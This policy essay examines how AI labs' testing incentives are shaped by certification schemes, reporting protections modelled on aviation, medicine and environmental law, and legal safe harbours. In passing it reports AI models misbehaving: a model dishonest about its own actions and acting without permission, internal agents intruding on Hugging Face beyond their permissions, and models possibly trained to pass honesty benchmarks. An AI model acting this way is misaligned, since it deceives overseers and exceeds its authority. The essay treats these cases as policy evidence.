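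The kind of test matters as much as the number of hours spent testing. A standard exam of direct questions would have missed the pathogen flaw from the opening example, and labs can train a model to do well on an exam they know in advance. If labs moved hours from open-ended red-teaming to fixed tests, they could therefore miss unexpected flaws even if total testing time stayed the same.

### Pressure to find less

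Under Anthropic's old policy, a test result could in principle halt the company's work. If a model crossed a certain capability threshold, Anthropic was supposed to pause unless it had stronger safeguards in place. The next thresholds concerned help with weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not meet the safeguards for these thresholds, which included protecting the models from government hackers, on the expected schedule unless it paused, possibly for years.

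He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" and to declare that the safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* similarly describes an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, which could give a misleading picture of the risk.

The new policy drops the implied promise to pause and commits Anthropic to publishing risk reports. Karnofsky expects honest reports to be easier to write now that a bad conclusion no longer triggers an automatic penalty. He was defending a change he had championed, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults. Still, few companies would want to admit that their risk assessments were under that kind of pressure.

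The pressure is strongest when the evidence is unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk of weapons misuse was low. More than nine months later, despite a large controlled experiment, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A model in this position would fail a certification rule that required the lab to prove safety, but pass one that required the regulator to prove danger. Under either rule, a lot of money would depend on how evaluators interpreted uncertain results.

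Using the earlier worked example, suppose a model has a 20% chance of a serious flaw that the lab could not fix, and the launch would earn $50m in profit. A test that catches the flaw half the time has a 10% chance of blocking the launch, for an expected loss of $5m. A test that catches it one time in ten has a 2% chance of blocking the launch, for an expected loss of $1m. The weaker test would therefore save the lab an expected $4m. It would also let more flawed models through, but this would add only about $0.24m in expected liability, at the example's $3m for each flaw the lab did not know about.

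Such a lab has a strong reason to choose the weaker test, unless the regulator chooses the test or someone independent runs it. Even then, the lab could train the model to pass. Gallagher reports that xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding. A later model scored 49%, which could be a coincidence, but pressure to pass could also explain it.

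Pressure can affect both a test result and what a company does with it. In February 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as highly capable at hacking, an unwelcome finding. Under the company's framework, that rating appeared to require safeguards against the model acting on its own against people's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The testers had reported the capability, and the dispute was over whether it required those safeguards.

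OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence that a bad test result can stop a planned launch. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. News that it would not came out on 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, whose report Mint carried, that the model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Jain said the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor but did not quite meet OpenAI's bar.

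No regulator had to approve the model, so OpenAI accepted the cost of a blocked launch voluntarily. But the Hugging Face intrusion had drawn intense attention to its agents that summer, which made it unusually risky to release a model that exceeded its permissions. Outsiders are also more likely to learn about a canceled launch than about findings that a lab's staff played down. The decision shows that testers at one lab could stop a release while managers kept the final say, but not how those testers would behave if a failed test meant an automatic ban.

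### The schemes in place and under discussion

Several American schemes, some in law and some only proposed, would have outsiders look at a model or at the company that made it.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Can it stop a release? | Most likely effect on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal access before release | In force since June, voluntary | No | A wait of up to 30 days |
| Illinois audits | Enacted, start in 2028 | No | Staff time every year |
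| Senate draft | Under negotiation, no public text | Yes, subject to the courts | Pressure on results |
| Cantwell's framework | Principles, no bill text | Probably | Waiting, repeat audits, staff time and pressure on results |

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Agencies use the time to test for cybersecurity risks, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*.

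A fixed window prevents the long queues in the earlier table. If reviewers are short of staff, the model still launches on day 30 but gets a shallower review. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues doubt that the window is long enough, noting that the government took about two months to coordinate a response to Anthropic's Mythos model. They also expect that some developers may skip a voluntary wait. The government keeps its benchmarks classified, which makes them harder to train against, but labs may also struggle to learn what to fix.

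Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). But the developer chooses the auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

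The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, although the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. By contrast, Schwarcz and colleagues found that after data breaches, many lawyers told investigators to leave out recommendations or write nothing. Plaintiffs will be able to read the published version of the audit report, so developers' lawyers will probably argue over its wording.

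These audits do not delay a launch, and an unfavorable result does not block it. Their main burden is the skilled staff they require. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, since financial auditors may lack AI expertise and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience. Audit firms will therefore probably recruit from the same small group that labs and outside evaluators rely on for red-teaming. OpenAI nevertheless endorsed the law, according to Crowell & Moring.

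US Senate negotiators aim to go further by letting the government block the release of models it considers unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary could also ask developers to prove they take reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test their products, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Nobody has published the bill's text, and the negotiators disagree about who should run the tests, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Trump has suggested he would not sign such a bill.

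Under this draft, a model could go on sale unless officials objected, so most models would not have to wait for approval. The pressure would be on the few tests that might lead officials to object. If the lab ran those tests, it would have the incentive described above to choose weak ones. Government testers would have no stake in the launch, but they would need access to the model and enough skilled staff to find what the lab had missed.

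The framework that Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published in October comes closest to certification. According to MeriTalk, independent auditors would verify that developers meet federal safeguards before releasing covered models. NIST would write the standards, and the government and outside experts would test models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell has left enforcement open, though a committee aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. Democrats won the Senate in November, so Cantwell could chair the committee from January 2027.

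Continuous testing would suit frequently changing models better than a certificate for one version. The eventual bill would have to settle whether each update needs a new audit, and experience with encryption modules suggests that this matters a great deal. A House draft from June would instead stop states from requiring tests before release, according to CNA.

### The case for certification

In the worked example, a lab that expected to find a flaw it could not fix saved $0.7m by skipping the test. If certification required the test, a lab that skipped it could not launch and would lose the whole $50m, far more than any fine in the current state laws. Certification would matter most for tests that customers do not ask for, such as those for pathogen risk.

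Competition matters just as much, because a lab that spends two extra months testing loses customers to a rival that does not. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity, which is one reason he opposed a promise to pause alone. Gallagher draws the opposite policy conclusion from the same facts, arguing that Anthropic's commitments failed because they applied only to Anthropic. A rule that covered every lab would let a careful one test for longer without falling behind. It would also ease the pressure on evaluators, since a bad result would no longer hurt their employer more than it would hurt a competitor, although it would still block a launch.

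Opponents answer that a domestic rule does not cover foreign competitors. Kit Conklin, an expert in deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues' collection, prefers the voluntary scheme because it avoids ceding the race to Beijing. Matt Petit, another contributor, points out that China already requires safety evaluations and official approval before release. Chinese developers therefore also have to wait, but their regulator checks for political alignment as well as safety, so its delays are a poor guide to how long a safety review alone would take.

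Certification also depends on good standards. Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to comply with California's law, according to Gallagher, and an auditor who checked the company against that document would probably pass the company. Someone other than the labs would have to write the tests, as an independent board does for company accounts in the United States. Critics of that idea, including the policy writer Dean Ball, argue that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the right standards. If the critics are right, certification could force labs to spend time on outdated tests.

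A rule on releases would also miss models that labs use only internally. Mint reports that many of the publicly known incidents in 2026 involved internal OpenAI models that the company never meant to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion to strengthen its security. OpenAI also began to require a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. To cover the models that broke into Hugging Face, lawmakers would have to require certification before internal use, when the lab's own red team may have barely started.

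## What legal protection did for reporting in aviation, medicine and environmental law

If people hide mistakes because they fear punishment, reports should rise when punishment stops and fall when it returns. Regulators and hospitals have tried removing punishment several times since the 1960s, so their record is much longer than that of the new AI laws.

### How a pilot reports a mistake

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

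The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a safety reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to discipline most people who used it. Few people reported, partly because the FAA both received the reports and could suspend their licences. In April 1976 the FAA had NASA collect the reports instead, because NASA does aviation research but cannot punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has run ever since.

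Suppose a pilot climbs past the altitude at which a controller told them to stop. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens if the pilot reports it:

1. The pilot sends NASA an account of the event, with their name on a separate strip of the form.
2. NASA checks whether the account describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it on with the name attached, to the Justice Department or the accident investigators and to the FAA.
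3. Otherwise an analyst may phone the pilot for more detail. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it and keeps no copy.
4. Staff remove anything that could identify the people involved. They may alert whoever can fix the hazard, and they add the most useful reports to a public database.

An FAA regulation forbids the agency to use a pilot's safety report, or anything derived from it, to punish the pilot, a protection lawyers call use immunity. If the FAA learns of the same incident from another source, such as radar, the pilot can produce the stamped strip that proves the report was filed. The agency may then record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the licence. This second protection, called transactional immunity, applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or sign of incompetence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot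 in violation of its rules in the previous five years, and the pilot must have filed the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month at first and about 8,800 a month in 2023, when the year's total was 106,087. It had received more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026. The FAA's circular states that nobody has breached a reporter's confidentiality under NASA's management.

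### What happened when the protection changed

From January 1968 the FAA promised not to punish anyone involved in a reported near collision, as its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) explains. It withdrew the promise at the end of 1971. Reports then "fell dramatically" and the FAA abandoned the reporting scheme, according to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980).

This episode is weaker evidence than it seems. Eisenbraun gives no figures and relies on testimony to Congress from people who were defending immunity in a later dispute. He also says the immunity ended after about a year, but it lasted four. According to the FAA's official chronology, quoted in the aviation blog Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the agency ended immunity because later reports only confirmed what it had learned from those of 1968. The agency also cancelled the reporting form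 the same day, according to its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972). Pilots then had to report by radio, by phone or through an FAA office and give their names, which might have deterred some of them even if immunity had continued.

Eisenbraun reports that the number of reports rose about tenfold after the programme moved from the FAA to NASA in 1976. The FAA had offered to waive discipline both before and after the move, and the main change was who received the reports. NASA also agreed to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of its database, and the pilots' and controllers' organisations, which had mostly opposed the FAA's version, now encouraged their members to take part.

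In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish transactional immunity, the original policy that one report by anyone protected everyone involved in the event. Bond told Congress that the policy had blocked 116 actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. By that count, immunity stopped about one case in four. Bond also complained that an airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

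John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the FAA, answered that the agency had lost more than a quarter of the blocked cases because it had failed to check with NASA within 45 days. NASA's managers added that when the FAA did check, NASA had a matching report only about 5% of the time.

The two sides compromised on narrower rules, which still apply and protect only the person who files. The number of reports kept growing, from about 3,000 a year at the start to 32,000 a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). Part of the growth may come from the narrower rules, because two pilots on the same flight now each need to file to be protected. NASA's newsletter currently urges readers, "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!", which is close to what Bond called abuse.

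Reynard, who directed NASA's incident reporting system, thought that such a system could conceivably start without transactional immunity (a waiver of penalties), but that use immunity was essential. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, he noted that the aviation community had not specifically asked for the waiver in the mid-1970s. By 1979, when pilots already had the waiver and stood to lose it, their groups told Congress that they could not do without it.

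| Change | Effect on reports | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| FAA ends immunity for near collisions, end of 1971 | Said to have fallen sharply; no figures | The FAA cancelled the form on the same day |
| NASA replaces the FAA as recipient, 1976 | Rose about tenfold | Fewer identifying details kept; support from pilots' and controllers' groups |
| FAA limits immunity to the person who files, 1979 | Kept rising | Each person now has to file separately |
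| Denmark protects reporters and obliges them to report, 2001 | About 15 a year before, more than 900 in the first year | The duty and the protection began together |

The Danish figures are for air traffic control. Parliament made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them, but also made failing to report an offence. The increase is the largest in the table, and it occurred in one small organisation whose managers had worked hard to win staff support.

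The EU adopted a similar combination of mandatory reporting and legal protection in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other staff must report listed safety events within 72 hours, and their employer then has 72 hours to tell the authorities. Governments generally may not penalise an unintended breach that they learn of only because someone reported it, and employers may not retaliate. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a manifest and severe disregard of an obvious risk. National criminal law still applies, so a pilot who reports could still be prosecuted. The duty and the protection took effect in every member country on the same date, so researchers have no comparison group.

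These European rules weaken one assumption behind the argument against AI reporting duties, that a duty to report must increase the penalty for having something to report. Lawmakers can impose the duty and limit the penalty in the same law.

### More reports and more safety

A rise in reports can mean more danger, more honest reporting or both. Suppose pilots make 1,000 mistakes a year and report one in ten, producing 100 reports. If they later make 500 mistakes and report four in ten, the total doubles to 200 even though flying has become safer. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes a New York Times report that near misses in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade, but that it was unclear whether safety had worsened or reporting had improved.

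A fall in reports is also hard to interpret. A reporting programme for business aviation received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from ACSF, the foundation behind the programme, gives winter weather and better safety as possible reasons, but also lower participation.

A regulator that relies on reports alone can also misjudge where accidents happen. Most of the hazardous near misses that pilots reported to the FAA in 1968 were in crowded airspace near large airports with air traffic control. Accident investigators found that most of that year's 38 collisions happened in uncongested airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. Pilots near big airports had more traffic to see and more reason to report.

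Somebody also has to act on the reports. NASA can send an alert but cannot make anyone repair a runway or redraw a chart. In January 2025 an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Shepardson (2026), in *FAA Admits Failure to Act on Warnings Before Jet-Copter Collision*, reports 15,200 incidents since 2021 in which commercial planes and helicopters came too close to each other near the airport, 85 of them close calls. The FAA restricted helicopter traffic there after the crash.

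The alerts have nevertheless led to fixes for particular hazards. In the 1970s two pilots separately reported that controllers at Las Vegas had assigned them an altitude too low to clear the surrounding hills. A single report might have looked like a pilot's confusion, but the second showed that the procedure was at fault. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

### Medical errors, apologies and lawsuits

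Pilots who report mistakes mostly need protection from their regulator, while doctors who admit them worry about being sued by the patient, which is closer to what AI developers fear.

The University of Michigan's health system used to pass most claims to a defence lawyer. From July 2001 it investigated each claim, admitted fault and offered compensation when it found an error, and explained its reasons and fought the claim when it didn't. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims from 1995 to 2007. The first two rows below compare rates before the programme with rates after February 2003, when it was fully running. The other rows count everything since July 2001 as "after".

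| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 hospital stays and outpatient visits | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, on the same basis | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to settle or close a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Closed claims in which the patient received money | 50.5% | 42.8% |

Lawsuits fell from 38.7 a year to 17. Multiplying those numbers by the average cost per lawsuit in each period gives a drop from about $15.7 million a year to $3.9 million, though 35 of the later claims were still open and could have raised the second figure. Claims that never became lawsuits did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

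The study has no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years. The health system employs its own doctors and has its own insurance company, so it could decide to admit fault without persuading anyone else. One co-author, Richard Boothman, ran the programme. Most important here, the study found that a hospital could admit mistakes without paying more, but it counted claims rather than reports of errors, so it did not measure whether staff admitted more mistakes.

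No law protected the hospital, but it shielded its staff by generally settling malpractice claims in its own name. Individual doctors therefore rarely appeared in the national database of malpractice payments, and they could help an investigation without damaging their own records.

By 2019, 39 states and the District of Columbia had passed apology laws, which keep a doctor's apology out of evidence if the patient sues. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) tested these laws using eight years of claims against 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. The laws raised both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly operate, but made no substantial difference for surgeons.

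A likely reason is that patients learn from an apology that there has been an error. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient now knows to look for other evidence. The Michigan programme also told patients about errors, but offered them money as well. The data come from a single specialty and give little indication of how many more doctors apologised, but they suggest a similar risk for AI labs. People deciding whether to sue could still read a lab's system card even if a law kept it out of court.

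Since 2004, Danish hospital staff have had to report events that harmed or nearly harmed patients. Hospitals remove names before sending the reports to a national database, and neither employers nor the authorities may discipline someone because of a report. Staff filed roughly 6,000 reports in the first year. A decade later the yearly total was above 100,000, but by then the law also covered family doctors, pharmacies and care homes, so the two figures are not comparable. Danish patients can claim compensation through a separate public scheme without proving anyone's fault, which makes candour less risky for staff than it would be in an American hospital.

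### Companies that audit themselves

The environmental schemes are the closest match to AI labs because they deal with companies, many of them large and all known to the regulator, whereas pilots, nurses and doctors report as individuals.

Since the mid-1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy that reduces fines for companies that find and report their own violations. Environmental fines have one part that takes away what a company saved by breaking the rules and another that reflects how serious the violation was. A company that reports a violation within 21 days of finding it can avoid all of the second part, or 75% of it if it found the violation by chance rather than through a regular system of audits. The EPA also generally won't recommend criminal charges against the company. The company must normally correct the problem within 60 days and take steps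 to prevent a repeat. The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm and those found through monitoring that the law already required.

More than 20 states went further, beginning with Oregon in 1993, by passing laws that kept companies' environmental audits out of court, waived penalties for violations that companies disclosed, or did both. The EPA opposed the secrecy because it could hide evidence of pollution, and it pressed several states to narrow their laws.

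Khanna and Widyawati (2011) found that, among plants owned by large American companies, those that audited themselves complied better with clean-air rules, which is some support for protecting audits. But companies that choose to audit may already be more careful, and statistical corrections cannot fully rule this out. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) studied hazardous waste in Michigan and did not find that audits improved compliance in the long run.

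*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation under the EPA's policy if they had immunity for it or had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement. A company that doesn't expect the regulator to find its violations has little reason to disclose them in exchange for a smaller fine.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies reported themselves with those the EPA discovered, and found that the typical disclosure was minor, often a failure to file a form or keep a record. Companies may commit many more paperwork violations than serious ones. But the EPA's policy also discourages them from admitting serious ones, since they still have to pay for the clean-up, give up the money they saved by not complying, and face lawsuits from neighbours, who are not bound by the EPA's promise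 of leniency.

An AI regulator that offered similar terms should expect similar results. It might receive hundreds of reports about badly labelled test records but very few about models that help with pathogens, and the high total would make the scheme look successful.

### Cruise's incomplete report

In 2023 Cruise, a self-driving car subsidiary of General Motors, gave its regulator an incomplete account of a crash. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

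Federal rules require companies to report serious crashes of automated vehicles within a day. Cruise's first report left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Its staff had connection trouble while playing a video of the crash to officials, and did not describe the dragging aloud. Lawyers Cruise later hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had already known about it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found that managers had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the original collision.

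California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. The company later paid about $2.1 million: $112,500 to a state regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more, because it could no longer run its service in its main market. The chief executive resigned that November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

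Federal regulators penalized Cruise for what it left out of its report. California also judged the cars unsafe, so a complete report might still have led to a suspension, and the case does not prove that Cruise would have been better off disclosing everything. Regulators found this omission, but there is no way to count any that other companies made undetected.

Cruise had no legal protection to lose by disclosing everything, and its managers apparently saw the report mainly as a risk to the company's reputation. Use immunity would not have reduced that risk much. Neither aviation's protections nor the EPA's would have covered an event with serious injuries.

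### What would work for AI labs

Removing names protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them and many make the same mistakes. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so an account of the Hugging Face intrusion would have pointed to very few companies even with every name deleted. Staff could also delete the kind of test, the target and the date, but other labs would then learn nothing from the account.

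Anonymity could still help a lab's employees if the report went to an outside body that did not name the sender to the employer. But a red team may have only ten members, so a manager could often guess who had sent the report. The Michigan arrangement, in which the institution answers for the error and individual staff keep a clean record, may suit employees better.

Aviation's choice of who receives reports is easier to apply to AI. Pilots began to report in large numbers when their reports went to an agency that could not punish them. California has done nearly the opposite by letting its emergency office share AI incident reports with the attorney general. It does exempt the reports from public-records requests, which avoids a problem in American aviation. The head of an airport association told senators that airports are sometimes denied safety information because they may have to publish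 it, according to AVweb's *The Close Calls We Don't Talk About*.

Waiving penalties would help a lab less than it helps a pilot. A suspended licence can end a pilot's income, but a large lab has more to fear from lawsuits than from state fines. Aviation offers little guidance on lawsuits. Reynard pointed out that most aviation incidents hurt nobody and so create no liability, and the American system does not protect reports of accidents. A red-team finding also starts out harmless, but it can later become evidence in a lawsuit.

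Whatever protective clauses lawmakers choose for AI, some of the conditions would also need rewriting. A pilot loses the waiver for five years after a violation, and a large lab runs so many tests that it would probably lose the waiver in its first month. The violation must also be inadvertent, which fits a pilot who misheard an altitude but not a lab that finds the pathogen flaw and releases the model anyway. The EPA's requirement to correct the problem handles that case better, because a company that reports a violation but doesn't fix it loses protection.

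The EPA excludes legally required monitoring from protection. If the same exclusion applied to AI labs under SB 53, a regulator could treat every test named in a lab's framework as required by law and refuse to protect the findings. Only red-teaming beyond what the framework promised would qualify, so a lab would have a reason to promise fewer tests and have more of them count as voluntary.

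## How to design a safe harbour for AI labs

A safe harbour protects someone from specified legal consequences if they meet specified conditions. Aviation's version protects pilots from losing their licences and the EPA's reduces companies' fines, but neither prevents the lawsuits that AI labs mostly fear. Lawmakers therefore need to write separate terms for labs that specify which act earns protection, what the law shields and from whom, and when a lab loses protection.

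### How much a lab must gain by reporting

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models when people who break a rule will report themselves. Suppose the state catches a violation with probability *p* and imposes a fine *s*, but lets anyone who reports before being caught pay a smaller sum *r*. Staying silent costs *ps* on average, so a rational violator reports only if *r* is no more than *ps*. With a $1m fine and a 10% chance of detection, the reduced fine can be at most $100,000.

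A discount of this size deters as many violations as before, because a violator who reports pays $100,000 for certain and one who hides pays $100,000 on average. The state also no longer has to investigate the people who come forward.

Publicity and lawsuits lower the limit on the reduced fine. If reporting costs a lab $30,000 that it would avoid by staying silent, the reduced fine can be at most $70,000. For a large lab, these costs could far exceed the fine. In the earlier hypothetical, reporting an incident cost a lab $5m in lost business and legal fees, and the state uncovered one hidden incident in five. If an uncovered incident costs the lab the same $5m plus the $1m fine, hiding costs $1.2m on average, while reporting costs $5m even if the state waives the whole fine.

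To get labs to report incidents using fines alone, the state would have to charge at least $20m for a hidden incident. Alternatively, it could bring the cost of reporting below $1.2m by keeping the report confidential and out of court. Protecting the report therefore does more to encourage labs to come forward than discounting fines as small as those in the state AI laws.

Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large discount for someone who confesses when the authorities have little evidence, and a small one when they already have a lot. They also find that inspectors should look hardest at people who report nothing. Handling reports also costs money, so if the state would inspect only 10% of violators, inviting reports saves money only if an inspection costs more than nine times as much as handling a report. Inviting reports of every badly labelled test record could easily cost a regulator more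 than it saves, so a scheme for AI labs should cover only serious flaws.

Kaplow and Shavell assume in their model that violators know what they did, but acknowledge that a real firm may not, for example if it doesn't realise that a chemical it uses is regulated. A lower penalty for reporting gives a lab no reason to run the test that would reveal a flaw, so a safe harbour may need to protect testing as well as reporting.

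### Protecting the test, the report or the repair

A 1996 amendment to the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, protects banks that test their own compliance. For example, a bank might send a Black tester and a white tester with the same finances to ask about a loan. If the bank corrects any violation that the test probably revealed, loan applicants and government agencies generally can't use the results against it in a case under that law. The privilege covers only information that the test created, so it doesn't cover a statistical analysis of the bank's existing loan files.

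Red-teaming fits this rule well, because a model's answers to the red team don't exist until someone runs the test. But a bank loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results. Under that condition, a lab could lose it by publishing a fuller system card than the law requires, so a privilege for AI tests would have to let labs publish results without losing it.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 protects reports instead. It provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyberattack to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened. Nobody may obtain the report, or documents the company created solely to prepare it, in pre-trial discovery or use them in court. Governments generally can't penalise the company based on information they obtained solely through the report.

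The lab's opponents in a lawsuit can still obtain its logs and emails. They could also obtain the memo on the pathogen flaw from the opening example, because the red team wrote it for the lab's engineers and not for the government. A law of this kind makes it less risky for a lab to tell the government about a flaw, but the lab can still be penalized for knowing about it.

Colorado's first AI act covered discrimination by AI systems in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Statutes* (2024) gave developers a defence if they discovered and cured a violation through adversarial testing or red-teaming. They also had to follow a recognised risk-management framework, according to Rice's *SB 189* (2026), which compares the act with its 2026 replacement. The developer bore the burden of proof. The defence did not protect a company that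 ignored a violation it found, or one that found a problem it could not fix. Fear of knowing about a flaw discourages testing most in the second case.

The defence never took effect because Colorado replaced the act before its start date of 30 June 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law dropped the red-teaming defence and most of the duties it accompanied, such as the duty of reasonable care and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general.

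Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, the attorney general must still generally give a developer 60 days to cure a violation before suing, if a cure is possible. The attorney general may skip this period if the developer broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A developer might therefore lose the 60 days if its own tests had revealed the violation, but would keep them if it had never tested.

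The rewrite may favour ignorance in another way. Rice's comparison, made while the rewrite was still a bill, shows that the original act required developers to tell their business customers about "known or foreseeable" risks, whereas the bill covered only known risks. A developer that tests less would therefore have fewer risks to disclose.

Texas kept a red-teaming defence in its *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026. A court may not find a developer liable if the developer discovers a violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". Read literally, this defence does not require the developer to fix the violation. The act separately gives every accused developer 60 days to cure a violation and bars penalties for systems that have not been deployed.

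The Texas defence is generous, but it shields developers from little liability. Most of the act's prohibitions depend on intent, such as the ban on developing a system that deliberately encourages people to commit crimes. If a red team finds that a model helps with pathogens, that is not a violation in Texas unless the developer intended the model to do so. The fines are also small, at most $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured, or up to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

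### Shielding a lab from regulators, prosecutors and victims

The Colorado and Texas defences apply only to lawsuits brought by the state. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) limited the defence to lawsuits by the attorney general. Someone who lost a job because of a biased system could still have sued under discrimination law and asked for the red team's notes.

Germany also protects companies only from the state. European law requires a company to notify the authorities of a serious breach of personal data, normally within 72 hours. Under Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, the authorities can use that notice against the company in criminal or fine proceedings only if the company consents. The rule reflects the principle that the state should not force people to incriminate themselves. It does not stop customers from suing over the breach.

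Several US states limit private lawsuits over data breaches. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches*, Ohio gives companies with appropriate security controls a defence against negligence and similar claims, and Tennessee blocks class actions unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. Connecticut lets victims sue but generally rules out punitive damages. The law firm favours broad protection and describes Connecticut's version as more restrained than Ohio's or Tennessee's.

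Connecticut's compromise suits AI flaws better than the others because a law that removed only punitive damages would reduce the penalty for knowing about a flaw and still let victims recover their losses.

| Law | Act it protects | What it shields | From whom | Repair required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US lending law, 1996 | Testing one's own compliance | Test results | Loan applicants and government agencies | Yes |
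| German data-protection law, 2018 | Notifying a breach | The notice | Authorities seeking fines, and prosecutors | No |
| US cyber-incident law, 2022 | Reporting an attack | The report and papers made only for it | Anyone in court, and most regulators | No |
| Colorado's original AI act, 2024 | Finding and fixing a violation | The developer | The attorney general | Yes |
| Texas AI act, 2025 | Finding a violation, including by red-teaming | The developer | The attorney general | Not for this defence |

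The state laws on frontier models offer developers less protection. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the Illinois clause on good-faith statements a limited safe harbour. Such a clause helps a lab that said its filter worked and honestly believed it, but not one that accurately reports a flaw it hasn't fixed.

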